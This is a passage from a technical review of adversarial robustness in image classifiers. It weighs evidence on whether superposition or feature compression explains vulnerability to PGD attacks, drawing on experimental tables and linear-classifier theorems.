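These experiments change robustness and measure how superposition changes. Gorton and Lewis did not test whether reducing superposition makes real networks more robust, because they had no way to control superposition in such networks.

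Stevinson and colleagues came closer to this test. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores, and varied its width. In the table, overlap is the mean absolute cosine between the directions of different classes. The last column is the share of correctly classified images that the network still got right under PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

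| Dimensions for ten classes | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Overlap fell by about four fifths from the narrowest layer to the widest, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and the robust share of correct answers fell. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability does not simply come from reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width while robust accuracy hardly changed. The results also show that removing most of the overlap between class directions does not make an image classifier robust. The experiment did not control superposition in the earlier layers, which may still contain plenty of it.

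The width did affect the form of the attacks. The angles between class directions predicted how an attack shifted the scores of the classes not involved in it, with a correlation of 0.89 in two dimensions but 0.16 in ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So overlap shapes attacks when there is a lot of it, but attacks can still succeed through other weaknesses when there is little.

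Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly the activation is spread over the autoencoder's directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that belongs to direction i, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Four equally active directions give F = 4. If one of them has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition. On 100 toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values, while features per dimension calculated from the autoencoder's weights failed.

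They then used PGD to train networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it lowered F by up to 60%. The effect also depended on width, as networks with a single hidden layer lost features at 8 units regardless of the number of classes, but gained them at 512 units even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many.

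If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, robust networks should generally have less of it, and these results contradict that. They may not conflict with the reconstruction errors that Gorton and Lewis report, because the two studies measure different things on different datasets. A layer could use more features and still be easier to reconstruct. Neither study measures the angles between features, which determine the interference.

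The count F depends on the size of the autoencoder and on how strongly its training favours sparse activations, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. They trained the networks with perturbation budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ budgets, even the smallest is more than three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and networks trained against such large perturbations may not be typical of robust classifiers.

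### Too few features instead of too many

A rival theory is that networks have adversarial examples because they rely on too little of the input. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, compare networks with a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest training point. Two classes may differ in thousands of pixels, but if the network's decision depends on only one direction, an attacker only has to cancel the part of the difference along that direction.

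Their main theorem assumes d training points in d dimensions. Each coordinate is an independent standard normal number, and each point has a class of its own. The network's score for a class must be exactly 1 on the point of that class and exactly 0 on all the others. The proof also treats the network as linear. With a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, two things are then true:

- The nearest-point classifier withstands any change shorter than about √(2d)/2.
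- Some change no longer than a constant C, which doesn't depend on d, makes the network choose the wrong class.

The network's robustness relative to the nearest-point classifier therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the nearest-point classifier withstands changes of length up to about 39. In the proof, a change with a root-mean-square length of 2 is enough to swap two of the network's scores.

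For a class's output to be 0 on the other d − 1 points, its weights must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one direction. The training point has a length of about √d, or 55 in this example, but its component along that direction has an average length of only 0.8. The attacker needs to change only that component.

Much of the fragility comes from requiring scores of exactly 0. Suppose instead that the score for class j is the dot product of the input and training point xⱼ, divided by d. Each training point then scores about 1 for its own class and, when d = 3,072, within about 0.1 of 0 for the others. This classifier is also linear and gets every training point right, but it withstands nearly as large a change to the input as the nearest-point classifier.

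The two linear classifiers also have the same condition number, κ. If X is the matrix whose columns are the training points, the fragile classifier multiplies its input by X⁻¹ and the robust one by Xᵀ/d. The singular values of X⁻¹ are the reciprocals of those of X, so κ is the same for both. Along the directions in which the training points vary least, the fragile classifier stretches its input most and the robust one stretches it least.

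Another theorem gives the same conclusion for linear networks trained on 2ᵈ points in two classes. To test it, Gao and colleagues trained linear networks on such data with d = 12. On average, the theory predicted 33% of the best possible robustness, and the trained networks had 36%. This comparison includes only the 18 of 50 experiments in which the network reached perfect training accuracy and had weights close to the direction the theorem assumes.

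For non-linear networks, the theory uses the angle θ between the gradient of the gap between two scores and the straight line from one class to the other. If the gradient has about the same size everywhere, the attacker needs only |cos θ| times the change the nearest-point classifier would require. The theory doesn't explain why training would make the angle large. A theorem for these networks gives a ratio of order 1/√d, but it models the gradients as random vectors unrelated to the difference between the classes, which assumes much of what needs explaining.

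On MNIST, Gao and colleagues turned five pictures of a 7 into a 1 by erasing part of the top stroke, and compared the size of the attack with half the distance between the original and edited pictures. The attack needed between 25% and 82% of that half-distance. A prediction based on the gradients along the line between the pictures was fairly close in four cases, but in the fifth it was 35% when the attack needed 82%. They also attacked four ImageNet photographs of English springers to get them classified as Afghan hounds. These attacks needed 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound photograph, and the theory predicted 3% to 8%.

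The ImageNet comparison is hard to interpret because two photographs of dogs also differ in background, pose and lighting. A good classifier should ignore most of these differences, so even a robust classifier's gradient would make a large angle with the line between the photographs. Gao and colleagues did not compare ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which would have shown whether the angle falls as robustness rises. The angle does fall in the two-feature example analysed earlier.

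They also reject the idea that non-robust features are a separate kind of pattern that should be removed from the data. In their theorems, the fragile direction is a remnant of the difference that a robust classifier would use in full, so removing it would also damage the robust feature. This resembles the finding in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that a robust feature may consist of many fragile ones. They cite the weak robustness of networks trained on robustified images as evidence that the data can't be the cause, but the study they cite found that non-robust features remained in those images.

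Superposition and compression can occur in the same network. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions while the gap between two class scores depends on only a few directions in the image. Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images assigned to one class and found that far more directions constrain the decision in the most robust networks than in an ordinary one, which is consistent with compression.
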